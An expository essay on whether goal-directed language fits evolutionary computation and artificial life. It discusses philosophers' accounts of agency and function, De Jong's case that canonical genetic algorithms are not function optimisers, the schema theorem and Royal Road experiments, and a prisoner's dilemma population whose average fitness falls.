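# Goal-directed language in evolutionary computation and artificial life

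## What can have a goal in an evolving system

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science in which programmers solve problems by copying, altering and selecting candidate solutions over many generations. In the neighbouring field of artificial life, researchers build systems in software, hardware or living tissue that behave in some respects like living things. People in both fields describe their work in terms of purpose, saying that selection "searches" for solutions and that digital creatures "cheat". Philosophers call explaining something by the purpose it serves teleology. Biologists have argued over teleology since Darwin, whose theory accounts for apparent design in nature without a designer.

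After a week spent evolving controllers for a simulated four-legged robot, an experimenter has one that gets the robot across the floor, and says that "evolution found a way to walk". The sentence is typical of these fields, and it allows three answers to the question of whose goal walking was.

A goal mentioned in a description of an evolving system may belong to the designer, the process or the organism. Suppose a run produces a walking robot. The goal may be the designer's, if the experimenter wanted a walking robot and arranged the run to get one. This use is literal, since people do want things. A writer may instead attribute the goal to the process, as though selection had been trying to produce a walking gait. Or the goal may be the organism's, where "organism" includes evolved robots and programs as well as animals. In that case, the robot walks because it is trying to get across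 the floor. These claims are independent, so an argument that establishes one doesn't settle the others. The experimenter can want walking even if the robot has no goals, and a wolf can want to eat though nobody designed it.

### The evolutionary algorithm

How plausible each answer is depends in part on what the computer does. A basic evolutionary algorithm runs as follows.

1. Population. The computer generates a set of candidates, usually at random. For the robot, each candidate might be a string of numbers that fixes when and how far the joints bend.
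2. Scoring. The computer runs every candidate in the simulator and works out a number for it, such as the metres it covers in ten seconds.
3. Copying. The computer draws candidates to copy, with better odds for higher scores.
4. Variation. The computer changes some of the copies at random (mutation) and often splices together parts of two parents (crossover).

The new candidates replace the old ones, and the cycle repeats from the scoring step until time runs out or the experimenter is satisfied.

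In the simplest copying rule, a candidate's chance at each draw is its share of the total score: *p*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ / Σ*f*ⱼ. Take four robots that cover 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres. The total is 10, so their chances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The average distance among the parents is 2.5 metres. Among the copies, before any mutation, the expected average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3 metres. The gain of half a metre equals the variance of the scores divided by their mean (1.25 / 2.5), and it needs nothing else. At no step did the computer consult a description of walking or look further ahead than the next round of copying. (The sum assumes that each robot's score is fixed. Where a candidate's score depends on which others it meets, selection can drag the average down.)

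The score is the fitness function, a rule that the experimenter writes and the computer uses to decide which candidates to copy. Biologists usually use "fitness" to mean reproductive fitness, which is how many offspring an organism leaves, or tends to leave, and has a value even if no one wrote a score. In the algorithm, the copying rule links the two, so the same fitness function can produce different reproductive fitness under different copying rules. With four draws under the proportional rule, the 4-metre robot gets 1.6 copies on average and the 1-metre robot gets 0.4. Under another common rule, the tournament, the computer picks two different candidates at random and copies the better one. In four draws, the best robot then averages 2 copies and the worst gets none. The best robot would still average 2 if it covered 400 metres.

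Some systems have no fitness function. A researcher can fill a computer's memory with programs that copy themselves imperfectly and let them compete for space. Some programs leave more copies than others, so they differ in reproductive fitness, but nobody has stated what they should be good at. The physicist Norman Packard called adaptation without an explicitly stated goal, as in nature, "intrinsic adaptation", to distinguish it from "extrinsic adaptation" to such a goal, as with the robots and their ten-second trial.

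This distinction affects which of the three readings are possible. Under extrinsic adaptation the designer always has a goal, and a sentence like "evolution found a way to walk" can often be read as a loose statement about that goal. Even then, the score may not match what the designer wanted. If the score is distance in metres, a robot that rolls across the floor can do well and still disappoint an experimenter who wanted steps. Under intrinsic adaptation the designer may have wanted evolution to happen, but had no goal for any particular trait that evolved. Anyone who still says that the programs "found a way" to copy themselves faster must be attributing the goal to the process or to the programs.

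### Selection as an agent

Critics of Darwin complained that he wrote of natural selection as an active power or a deity. In the third edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1861), he answered that nobody objects to an author who speaks of gravity as ruling the planets, that everyone knows what such expressions mean, and that they are "almost necessary for brevity". By Nature he meant only the combined action and product of many natural laws. Such shorthand is safe as long as its users can restate it in literal terms, as they can with gravity. Few people leave an astronomy lesson thinking that the sun has intentions for the earth, but many come away from evolution thinking that it is moving towards a goal.

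This way of reasoning is generally called agential thinking. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, defines it as modelling an entity or process as making a choice to achieve a goal. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha, in a 2018 book, divided it into two types. Type 1 treats the products of selection as agents, usually organisms but sometimes genes or groups. Type 2 treats selection itself as the agent, as popular writing does with "Mother Nature". Okasha would drop type 2 because, as Veit reports the argument, the metaphor encourages a false picture of selection as a directed process that leads to ever higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms. The objection does not depend on selection lacking beliefs and desires, which all sides grant.

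Daniel Dennett, who often writes of Mother Nature, has a general theory of when such talk is in order. He calls it the intentional stance, and it is a recipe for prediction. Treat the thing in front of you as a rational agent. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. Then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants in the light of those beliefs. People who play against a chess computer do this all the time, and do better than they would by thinking about circuits. For Dennett there is no further question whether the computer really has beliefs; if the recipe predicts well, the thing is an agent in the only sense worth having. (Other researchers have since given the stance formal versions.)

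Selection fits the recipe poorly. In *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, von Bülow (2014) agrees with Dennett that a purely physical description hides real patterns in natural selection, but objects that Mother Nature's "beliefs" play no role, since she simply does what she "desires". In the robot run, for example, saying that selection believes the fourth robot to be the best walker adds nothing to saying that the fourth robot has the highest score. Something whose beliefs never affect the prediction is an agent only in a weak sense, and von Bülow proposes a simpler framework for selection processes.

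### Goals and functions in organisms

Biologists who rejected purpose in the evolutionary process could still accept it in organisms. A salmon can aim for the stream where it hatched without evolution having aimed to produce salmon. Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy" in 1958 to keep the two kinds of purpose apart. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that the word was meant to describe a goal-directedness in living things that is objective and scientifically respectable, and that implies no plan behind evolution.

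Ernst Mayr took up the term and defined a teleonomic process as one that an evolved program guides to an endpoint, where it stops. The program exists before the process begins, which removes the old worry that a goal would have to cause things from the future. Mayr chiefly meant a genetic program. Okasha finds this part of the account weak because genes constantly respond to their surroundings, and calling the genome a program is at best a metaphor. This objection does not apply to evolved software, since a robot's controller is literally a program. But Mayr's account requires the program to encode the goal, and a program that controls a robot's legs need not contain anything that represents the far side of the floor.

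Mayr's contemporary Ernest Nagel defined goal-directedness by behaviour instead. In his account, a system is goal-directed if it can reach the endpoint by different routes and from different starting points, and if it corrects for disturbances on the way. The standard counterexample is a marble in a bowl, which reaches the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push. Nagel added a condition to exclude it. Okasha doubts that any version of the view succeeds, mainly because behaviour does not single out one goal. Many endpoints fit the same movements, and the goal may no longer exist, as when a salmon heads for a stream that has dried up. He is more hopeful about the idea that a goal-directed system contains an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. If that idea fails too, the processes that people call goal-directed may have little in common except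 that they seem goal-directed to human observers.

It takes less to have a function than to have a goal. A stag's antlers are for something, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. Larry Wright gave the modern analysis of function in the 1970s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) states it, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why there are hearts. Wright's definition is too broad as it stands. In a counterexample of Christopher Boorse's, a hose leaks gas, which knocks out the one person who would have mended it. The leak is there because it lets out gas, but no one would call that its function.

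Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander define a trait's function by its history of selection. Its selected-effect function is the effect for which past selection favoured it, and which therefore explains why the trait is there. This requires neither a mind nor backward causation, since the pumping of earlier hearts explains the present ones. It doesn't seem to require a biological organism either. If a number in the robot's string spread because it lifted the left foreleg and so raised the scores of earlier robots, then that number is literally for lifting the leg.

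Critics of the account point out that William Harvey knew what hearts do two centuries before Darwin, so natural selection can hardly be part of what everyone means by "function". Millikan replies that she is explaining a theoretical term of modern biology, not ordinary usage. Christie and colleagues argued in 2022 that selection is often too complex for one past effect to explain a trait, for instance where the trait helps when rare and harms when common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Okasha answered that the problem is less serious if such populations usually settle into a stable state. Robert Cummins's 1975 account leaves out history and defines a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of the whole. On that view, one can identify a robot's functions by examining the finished robot, without a record of the run.

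A behaviour's function can also differ from its goal. Plankton move up and down in the water every day. They follow the light, and Wright noticed that experimenters can steer them with lamps. But as Okasha argues in correcting Wright's example, selection probably favoured this movement for a benefit that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators. Experimenters can use lamps to find out what plankton respond to, but they need the evolutionary history to explain why.

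Type 1 agential thinking deliberately treats a behaviour's function as if it were the organism's goal. For example, worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may say that the bees want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. On Okasha's reading, the bee has no such want, since its behaviour is rigid and its nervous system is simple. The biologist's statement is about why the behaviour evolved, and it is harmless unless someone takes it to describe what motivates the bee.

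Okasha argues that the concept of a goal adds something to that of a function, because functions belong to individual traits whereas a goal belongs to the whole organism. Describing an organism as having a goal assumes that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single end, its fitness. Okasha calls this unity of purpose. The assumption usually holds, but where it fails, describing the organism as an agent is misleading, because asking what it is trying to achieve will not explain its traits or behavior. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome whose genes destroy all sperm that bear a Y. Those males produce far fewer viable sperm, and the trait spread because it benefits the chromosome. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This behavior benefits the fluke,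 which needs a sheep to complete its life cycle.

Wilson, in a review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, points out that human beings remain agents despite a good deal of inner conflict, so the unity required for agency must come in degrees. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria make the plant male-sterile. Okasha treats this as the genes' goal and not the plant's. Wilson asks, half playfully, why one should not say instead that the plant tolerates the sterility, or has decided to put up with it. The question exposes a weakness, because if an account of an agent can accommodate a trait that works against the agent, it is hard to see what trait it would rule out.

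### The dispute over agential thinking

Peter Godfrey-Smith, in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, called the agential view of evolution "something of a trap". He granted that it can help people to reason, but worried that it draws on habits of thought people use in dealing with one another, which are hard to suppress. He borrowed Richard Francis's phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the tendency to see reasons and plots behind every evolutionary outcome. The psychological claim is reasonable, and Veit cites an experiment by Heider and Simmel (1944) in which people who watched a film of two triangles and a circle moving about a box attributed intentions to the shapes. An explanation in terms of agents will therefore feel satisfying whether or not it is correct.

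Dennett replied in a set of reviews of the book (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues 2011, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*). He had expected the book to give many examples of biologists misled by agential thinking. He found none, though he found Godfrey-Smith himself writing that one level "suppresses" reproduction at another and that "reproductive interests" can be aligned. Dennett is not troubled that such language mixes the literal and the metaphorical, because he sees no sharp line between real agents and as-if agents.

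Veit set out to supply the missing examples. The best of them concerns the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which grows in beakers of broth. Some mutants make a glue that binds cells into a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Further mutants live in the mat without making glue, so they multiply faster and eventually cause the mat to collapse. Microbiologists called them cheats. Rainey and Kerr suggested in 2010 that the cheats might also allow mats to reproduce, because they can leave and act as seeds for new ones. Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested the idea in 2014 and found that groups whose life cycle included the cheats reached a higher fitness than groups under a regime that purged them. Veit and the biologist Corina Tarnita think the word "cheat" had hidden this possibility, because people who see the cells as a problem to be solved are unlikely to consider them a group's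 means of reproduction. Tarnita prefers the terms "producers" and "non-producers".

This is evidence, but weaker than Veit needs. It rests on how obvious the hypothesis looks in hindsight, and nobody has identified a researcher who thought of it and dropped it because of the word. Veit also concedes that the mistake may have been calling these particular cells cheats, rather than thinking about agents in general.

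Godfrey-Smith's own example was Richard Dawkins's claim that evolution by natural selection requires replicators, things like genes that persist through faithful copying. He traced the claim to the agential picture, in which an agent that pursues a goal over many generations has to last that long, at least in the form of copies. But selection can work without faithful copies if offspring tend to resemble their parents, as when tall parents tend to have tallish children. If this explanation of Dawkins's claim is right, goal talk introduced a false belief into a very influential theory. The biologist David Queller, in his contribution to Dennett and colleagues, accepts the point about replicators but disputes the explanation. He writes that he constantly reasons about genes as agents and has never felt driven to Dawkins's conclusion.

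Queller defends the practice because it is quick. Suppose an allele, a variant of a gene, gives a full sibling one extra offspring but leaves a half sibling with three fewer. Working out whether selection will favour it takes a while with a model that tracks gene frequencies. W. D. Hamilton's rule of inclusive fitness lets one ask what the allele "wants", which is more copies of itself, and weight each relative's gain or loss by the chance of sharing the allele through common descent, which is one half for a full sibling and a quarter for a half sibling. The gain is 1 × 1/2 and the loss is 3 × 1/4, so selection will not favour the allele.

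Gardner (2019) goes further in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*. Evolutionary biologists often derive predictions by asking what the best version of a trait would be, and a trait can only be best for some agent with some goal. This reasoning doesn't require believing that real traits are at their best, just as modelling a population of 10.4 rabbits doesn't require believing in fractional rabbits. For Gardner, the testable predictions it yields justify using the agent concept. In a group of genetically identical cells, the interests of cell and group coincide, so treating either as the agent gives the same predictions and both are valid agents. A white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium may be pursuing its own ends or the body's, and Gardner sees no scientific reason to choose between them. By this standard, attributing a goal can be useful even if there is no fact about whose goal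 it is.

Veit reports that Okasha answers Gardner by saying that a habit's popularity does not show that it is useful, especially when the habit is nearly addictive. That seems a fair reply to an appeal to common practice, but it does not apply to Queller's calculation, because anyone can check the result.

### A test for goal descriptions

The parties disagree mostly about what goal language does for its users, so it makes sense to ask two questions about each evolving system. Does the goal description predict anything that a competent person using the plain causal description would be likely to overlook? Does it predict anything false? The plain description is the kind Godfrey-Smith recommends, an account of what happens next given a particular population and mutation. A complete one would miss nothing in principle, which is why the first question is about what its user would overlook.

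Queller acknowledges that his method fails the second question in some cases. Genetic drift, the random change of gene frequencies in small populations, has no agenda, so reasoning about optimal strategies does not help explain it. Sickle-cell disease is a harder case. Someone who asks what would be best for people in a malarial region will predict resistance to malaria and healthy blood cells. Many people there lack one or the other because the same gene affects both. Two copies of one variant leave a person open to malaria, two copies of the other cause sickle-cell disease, and only a person with one of each avoids both. Queller blames the missing genetic knowledge, not the metaphor, and shows that one can still reason correctly about each variant as an agent, but the prediction about the person was false.

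Questions about an organism's goal can be answered by experiment, and Okasha describes two examples. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson considered rats that press a lever for food which the experimenter has since taught them to dislike. A rat that presses because it wants the food should stop, while one that presses only from habit should continue. Dickinson argues that rats do meet his criteria for goal-directed action, so by saying that they want the food we can predict a change that we couldn't predict from their past presses alone. Experiments showed that *Portia* spiders, by contrast, don't plan the long detours they take to stalk prey, although they seem to survey the ground carefully first and lose sight of the prey on the way. They steer from moment to moment by whether there are horizontal lines in their field of view, so anyone who assumes they have a plan will mispredict their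 behaviour when the lines no longer lead to the prey.

We can test the walking robot the same way by putting a box in its path. If the robot is trying to reach the far side of the floor, it should go round the box or at least move differently when it reaches it. If evolution has given it a fixed sequence of joint movements, it will keep walking into the box until the ten seconds are up.

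## A genetic algorithm on a simple curve, and whether it seeks the maximum

In *Genetic Algorithms Are NOT Function Optimizers*, a 1992 workshop paper published in 1993, the computer scientist Kenneth De Jong used a curve with one obvious highest point, which makes it easier to judge whether an evolving population seeks that point. A function optimiser is a procedure for finding the input that gives a function its highest (or lowest) value. A genetic algorithm is the kind of evolutionary algorithm that John Holland developed at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and 1970s, in which the candidates are strings, usually of 0s and 1s. Engineers had had some success in using genetic algorithms to find maxima, and De Jong thought that his colleagues had gone from using them *as* optimisers to believing that they *are* optimisers. His criticism concerned the "canonical" version, which uses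 the proportional copying rule and replaces the whole population every generation.

### One run on *x*²

The function is *f*(*x*) = *x*² for *x* between 0 and 4, so its maximum is 16, at *x* = 4. De Jong writes each *x* as a string of fourteen binary digits, from all zeros for 0 to all ones for 4, and uses *f* as the fitness function.

A biologist would look at the strings themselves, and De Jong prints 26 of them for each of five generations. At the start, nine begin with a 1. By generation 5 all 26 begin with 11, and by generation 500 all but two begin with eight ones. The digits further right stay mixed because they add so little to the score that selection on them cannot outpace the scrambling by mutation and crossover. The population settles into a dynamic equilibrium. One of the strings printed for generation 200 consists of fourteen ones, the exact maximum, but none of those printed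 for generation 500 does. Their scores range from 15.42 to 15.99.

The strings, plotted as points on the curve, start out scattered, and by generation 20 they have clustered in a narrow strip at the right-hand edge. They stay near the top but do not converge on the highest point. De Jong adds that on a curve with several peaks, a canonical population usually clusters on one of the higher peaks, often but not always the highest.

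De Jong's last picture is a graph of scores over a hundred generations, with lines for the population's average, the average of all strings so far and the best string so far. The lines climb steeply and level off, as they would for any optimiser, and he thinks that graphs like this encouraged people to see genetic algorithms as optimisers. But the line for the best string can never fall, because it shows the best score so far even if the string that earned it no longer exists. The impression that the procedure holds on to its best result comes from the experimenter's records, since nothing in the strings or the points shows it doing so.

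In *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, Günter Rudolph proved that the algorithm finds the best string and loses it again infinitely often, whatever the starting population, the crossover method or the function (as long as the function isn't flat). Mutation can change any digit of any string, so any population has some chance of following any other. In the long run, there is therefore always a positive probability that the current population lacks the best string.

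Proportional copying also favours better strings less strongly near the maximum. De Jong imagines a population whose scores could range from 0 to 100 but already lie between 99 and 100. A string that scores 100 is then 1.00012 times as likely to be copied as one that scores 99.988, which amounts to one extra copy in about 8,300. He says that genetic algorithms lack a "killer instinct" because they reach the right region quickly but then progress slowly towards the best point in it.

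On some problems they do not get even that close. In *Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift*, Doerr (2020) studied OneMax, a standard test in which the score is the number of ones in a string of *n* digits. He proved that, for long strings, the canonical algorithm without crossover almost certainly needs exponentially many evaluations in *n* to find a string with at least 97.1 per cent ones. A larger population doesn't help. The average score stays at roughly *n*/2 or above, so even a perfect string gets only about two copies. At the usual mutation rate of one digit per string, about 37 per cent of copies come through unchanged. A perfect string therefore leaves an average of about 0.74 unchanged copies, so the best strings die out faster than they multiply. Doerr reports that Oliveto and Witt proved a similar failure for the version with crossover,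 though only for populations that are small relative to the length of the string.

### Holland's gambler

De Jong preferred a description that went back to Holland. According to Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996), Holland wanted to study adaptation as it occurs in nature and bring its mechanisms into computers, not to solve particular problems. The second edition of Holland's *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1992; first edition 1975) has a whole chapter on "The Optimal Allocation of Trials", while function optimisation shares one of six illustrations with control.

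The model in that chapter is a slot machine with two arms. One arm pays μ₁ on average and the other pays less, μ₂, but the gambler doesn't know which is which. She has *N* coins and wants the largest total winnings. Suppose that she puts *n* coins into the arm that looks worse so far and *N* − *n* into the one that looks better, and let *q* be the probability that she has them the wrong way round. Her expected loss, compared with playing the better arm throughout, is

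*q*(*N* − *n*)(μ₁ − μ₂) + (1 − *q*)*n*(μ₁ − μ₂).

With 100 coins, 10 of them in the worse-looking arm, a difference of 1 between the payoffs and a 5 per cent chance that she has misjudged which arm is better, the expected loss is 0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 10 = 14. Putting fewer coins into the worse-looking arm saves money if that arm really is worse, but makes her less likely to find out if it is better. In Holland's solution, the number of coins in the better-looking arm should grow exponentially with the number in the other, so she keeps testing the worse-looking arm, but more and more rarely.

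Every coin counts towards the gambler's result, whereas an optimiser's user cares only about the best single result. Judged by total winnings, a population that stays between 15.42 and 15.99 is doing well, and searching for the last hundredth would gain little. De Jong points out that it also makes sense not to use many trials on a high peak hidden in a poor region.

De Jong's description of the canonical algorithm as "attempting to maximize cumulative payoff" still attributes a goal to the process, just as "seeking the maximum" does. His description works better on the curve because it predicts the slow finish that the old one would lead people to overlook. He added that he considered it the best description available whether or not real genetic algorithms come near the gambler's ideal. The argument that they do rests on a theorem of Holland's.

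### The schema theorem

In Holland's analysis of genetic algorithms, the arms are schemas, which are templates for strings. The schema 11\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\* covers every fourteen-digit string that begins with two ones, and each asterisk stands for a digit that can be 0 or 1. Each string fits 2¹⁴ (16,384) schemas, so scoring one string gives a little information about all of them. Holland called this implicit parallelism.

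The schema theorem gives a lower bound on how many strings will fit a schema in the next generation. In the version that White (2014), in *An Overview of Schema Theory*, sets out, with simpler letters, it is

E(*m*′) ≥ *m* × (*F* / *A*) × (1 − *c* × *d* / (*L* − 1)) × (1 − *u*)ᵏ.

- *m* is the number of strings in the population that fit the schema now, and E(*m*′) is the expected number in the next generation.
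- *F* is the average score of the strings that fit, and *A* is the average score of the whole population.
- *c* is the probability that a string undergoes crossover, at a single random cut.
- *d* is the distance from the schema's first fixed digit to its last, and *L* is the length of the string.
- *u* is the probability that mutation flips any given digit, and *k* is the number of fixed digits.

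De Jong's opening generation can serve as an example if we treat the 26 strings he printed as the whole population. Six of them begin with 11. Their average score is 11.27, compared with 4.31 for all 26. The two fixed digits are adjacent, so *d* = 1 and *k* = 2. With a crossover probability of 0.6 and a mutation probability of 0.001, the bound is 6 × (11.27 / 4.31) × (1 − 0.6 × 1/13) × 0.999² ≈ 14.9. The theorem therefore predicts at least about 15 strings beginning with 11 in the next generation. If the fixed digits were the first and the last, any cut would fall between them, and the crossover factor would be 0.4 instead of 0.95.

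Nobody disputes the proof, which is elementary probability, but people do dispute the ideas built on it. If a short schema stays above average, the bound compounds from one generation to the next and the schema's share grows exponentially, which looks like the gambler's best policy. Holland and his students went on to propose the building block hypothesis, which holds that genetic algorithms work by finding short schemas with high scores and using crossover to join them into longer and better ones.

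One objection is that the theorem covers a single generation. Selection changes the mix of strings that match a schema, so the schema's average score now may be a poor guide to its average later. Mitchell gives an example by Grefenstette and Baker in which strings that begin with 111 score 2, strings that begin with 0 score 1, and all others score 0. Over all possible strings, those that begin with 0 average 1 and those that begin with 1 average only a half, so a gambler who knew the averages would favour 0. Under proportional copying, the strings that begin with 111 double relative to those that begin with 0 every generation, and soon nearly every string begins with 1. This is a good result for anyone who wants the maximum, but it doesn't fit the comparison with a slot machine. The machine's arms pay the same whatever the gambler does, while selection has raised the average score of strings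 that begin with 1 from a half to 2. Holland replied that the comparison holds only among schemas that fix the same positions, and only while scores within each are fairly uniform.

The theorem also accounts only for the schemas that crossover breaks up, not those it assembles, so it cannot show that the algorithm works by assembling schemas. White reports that Riccardo Poli and others later proved exact versions that include both effects, and versions that hold over more than one generation. These repaired the theorem but did not establish the hypothesis. Burjorjee (2008), in *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis needs two strong assumptions about the problem: that good short schemas are plentiful, and that good ones usually combine into better ones. He sees no reason to expect either when a programmer chose the encoding more or less ad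 hoc. He also quotes Wright and colleagues' 2003 statement that the traditional claims had "no basis in theory".

David Goldberg, the best-known advocate of the building block hypothesis, answered critics of its foundations by pointing out that people board aeroplanes without a mathematical proof that they can fly. That is a fair defence of using genetic algorithms, but it does not support the hypothesis, which is a claim about why they work.

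### The Royal Road

Researchers who believed the hypothesis tested it. *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, by Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, describes a function called R1 that the three had designed to suit a genetic algorithm. R1 scores strings of 64 digits, divided into eight blocks of eight. Each block of all ones earns 8 points, and an incomplete block earns nothing. The building blocks are short and valuable, and they combine perfectly, so the designers expected the function to lay out a "royal road" to the string of 64 ones. They also expected simple hill climbing, which alters one string at a time, to do badly, because up to eight digits have to be right before the score rises.

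One experiment compared a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers over 200 runs. Two of them, steepest-ascent and next-ascent hill climbing, never reached the maximum within the limit of 256,000 evaluations. The third hill climber flips one random digit and keeps the change unless the score falls.

| Method | Average evaluations to reach the maximum of R1 |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
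| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
| Steepest-ascent and next-ascent hill climbing | not reached in 256,000 |

The genetic algorithm took ten times as long as a hill climber, which used one string and no crossover. The hill climber needed close to the 6,549 evaluations that Mitchell and colleagues had calculated for it.

They trace much of the delay to what they call hitchhiking. When a string first completes a block, its high score lets it spread quickly through the population, along with zeros elsewhere in the string that did not contribute to the score. Soon most strings carry the same zeros, especially close to the completed block, and the population no longer tests alternatives at those positions. It therefore stops sampling many schemas at once, which implicit parallelism requires.

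By their formula, an idealised algorithm that recognised each block as soon as it appeared, stored it and joined it to the others would need only about 700 evaluations. It cannot be used in practice because it must know the blocks in advance, but it gives a standard to work towards. They then used a larger population on a 128-digit function with gentler rewards. The genetic algorithm completed the intermediate levels much faster than the hill climber and reached the third level about twice as often, though neither reached the top within a million evaluations. *Optimal Parameter Choices Through Self-Adjustment (2015)* reports that a newer genetic algorithm does well on royal road functions.

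This is better evidence of a misleading description than Veit's case of the bacterial "cheats", because the researchers recorded their expectation and then reported that it had failed. The idea that crossover's function is to assemble good parts misled them, and they could hold it without thinking that the algorithm wanted anything. De Jong had already argued that an objective function with all the right building blocks need not be easy to optimise, because the canonical algorithm is not an optimiser.

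### Making it serve the designer

A designer who wants the maximum can add several things to the canonical algorithm. The simplest is a record of the best string found so far. Rudolph proved that the algorithm converges with this addition: the probability that it holds the best possible string tends to 1. He attaches little importance to the result, since listing every member of a finite set also finds its maximum in finite time. The recorded string takes no part in breeding, so the population evolves just as it would without the record. The algorithm converges only when the record is included, and the only difference is the designer's decision to keep the best string.

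Elitism goes further and puts the best string back into the population, where it can continue to produce copies. This often helps, but De Jong warns that it can keep the search near a low peak when a function has many peaks.

Rank selection and rescaling both strengthen selection late in the run, when scores are close together. In rank selection, the computer sorts the strings by score and bases each string's chance of being copied on its place in the order. If the chances are proportional to rank in a population of 100, the best string gets 100 shares and the next gets 99, however close their scores. Rescaling changes the scores before copying. For example, subtracting 99.98 from scores of 100 and 99.988 leaves 0.02 and 0.008, which gives the better string two and a half times the other's chance.

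All these additions reflect preferences of the designer that the original score left out. A designer keeps a record or an elite string because the best result matters more than the average one, and uses ranking or rescaling because the gap between 99.988 and 100 is worth some effort. De Jong makes this point about rescaling when he says that if small differences matter to the goal, someone has to supply an incentive to exploit them. He adds that many such changes are known to lower cumulative payoff, so a designer who wants to maximize that payoff, as Holland's gambler does, would leave them out.

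Toffoli (1999), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, compares an engineer's specification to a contract. Natural evolution had no such specification for a fast cheetah. The same pressures might have produced a stealthy one, so we can say that the design was "for speed" only after the fact.

### Whether "optimiser" is a fair name

People name tools for what they do with them, so a stone used to hold down papers is a paperweight. By the same reasoning, a genetic algorithm that an engineer runs to find good designs is an optimiser, even if it is a mediocre one and has no inner tendency to seek the maximum. De Jong could accept nearly all of this. He ends by insisting that he doesn't question the usefulness of genetic algorithms for optimisation, and he calls the modified versions powerful and effective. In *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces*,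 Rudolph defines evolutionary algorithms as probabilistic optimisation algorithms whose design is inspired by biology. This is consistent with his earlier proof that the canonical genetic algorithm does not converge, because the later paper is about versions with elitism.

The name misleads readers who apply a result about one version to the other. In *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021) write that the canonical algorithm delivers the best string as the number of iterations goes to infinity. This is true if "delivers" means that the string will appear at some point, or if someone records the best string found, but Rudolph's theorem rules it out if "delivers" means that the population ends up keeping the string. They also repeat De Jong's warning and call it "restrictive and misleading" to see genetic algorithms only as function optimisers.

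Usage today is mixed. *A natural approach to studying schema processing (2017)* introduces genetic algorithms as a "hugely popular method for optimization". Theorists who study running times usually call them randomised search heuristics. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics (2020)* presents the canonical algorithm as one "to maximize a function", then describes the known results for it as not very encouraging. "To maximize" there states the user's purpose and makes no claim about what the algorithm tends to do. *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution (2015)* calls a model of natural evolution a "reasonable optimiser" on OneMax for suitable settings, but finds that a constant-factor change in one parameter makes its running time exponential.

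Mitchell suggests that "satisfice", which means to find something good enough, better describes what most users want, and recommends adding a hill climber for those who need the exact peak. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes other researchers who use the algorithms as scientific models of ecosystems, immune systems and the effect of learning on evolution, and who are not looking for a peak. Many of these models have no fitness function, and an organism's success depends on what the others around it do. A modeller who sees the best string vanish from such a population has no reason to add elitism, because natural populations also lose good variants by chance.

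## The prisoner's dilemma population, where selection lowers average fitness

People who give evolution a goal usually choose higher fitness. Birch's *Fitness maximization* quotes three textbooks on ecology and behaviour that come close to this, since they start from the assumption that natural selection maximises fitness. If "fitness" means the population's average fitness, a population that plays the prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample, because selection lowers the average in every generation until it can go no lower.

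In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 3 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. If a cooperator meets a defector, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the evolutionary version, each organism inherits its behaviour from a single parent rather than choosing it, meets others at random, and leaves a number of offspring equal to its average score.

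### The average falls

Let *x* be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *x*, so it scores 3*x*. A defector scores 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 4*x* + 1. The average for the population is

*x*(3*x*) + (1 − *x*)(4*x* + 1) = 1 + 3*x* − *x*².

The population starts with 90 per cent cooperators. Cooperators leave 2.7 offspring each and defectors leave 4.6, so the average is 2.89. In the next generation the share of cooperators is 0.9 × 2.7 / 2.89, or about 0.84, and the average drops to about 2.82. Repeating this calculation gives the rest of the table.

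| Generation | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 2.52 | 4.36 | 2.82 |
| 3 | 0.632 | 1.90 | 3.53 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0.313 | 0.94 | 2.25 | 1.84 |
| 7 | 0.053 | 0.16 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 9 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average score ends at 1, its lowest possible value, from any starting mix that includes some defectors. Defectors always outscore cooperators by *x* + 1, so their share grows, and the average falls as the share of cooperators shrinks. The average would be 3 if everyone cooperated. It stays at 1 once it gets there because a lone cooperator among defectors scores 0.

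*The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness* cites experiments with a similar result in φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. Viruses from cultures where many infect each cell act as defectors towards viruses from cultures where few infect each cell. The defectors are fitter while they are rare, but average fitness is lower once they have taken over.

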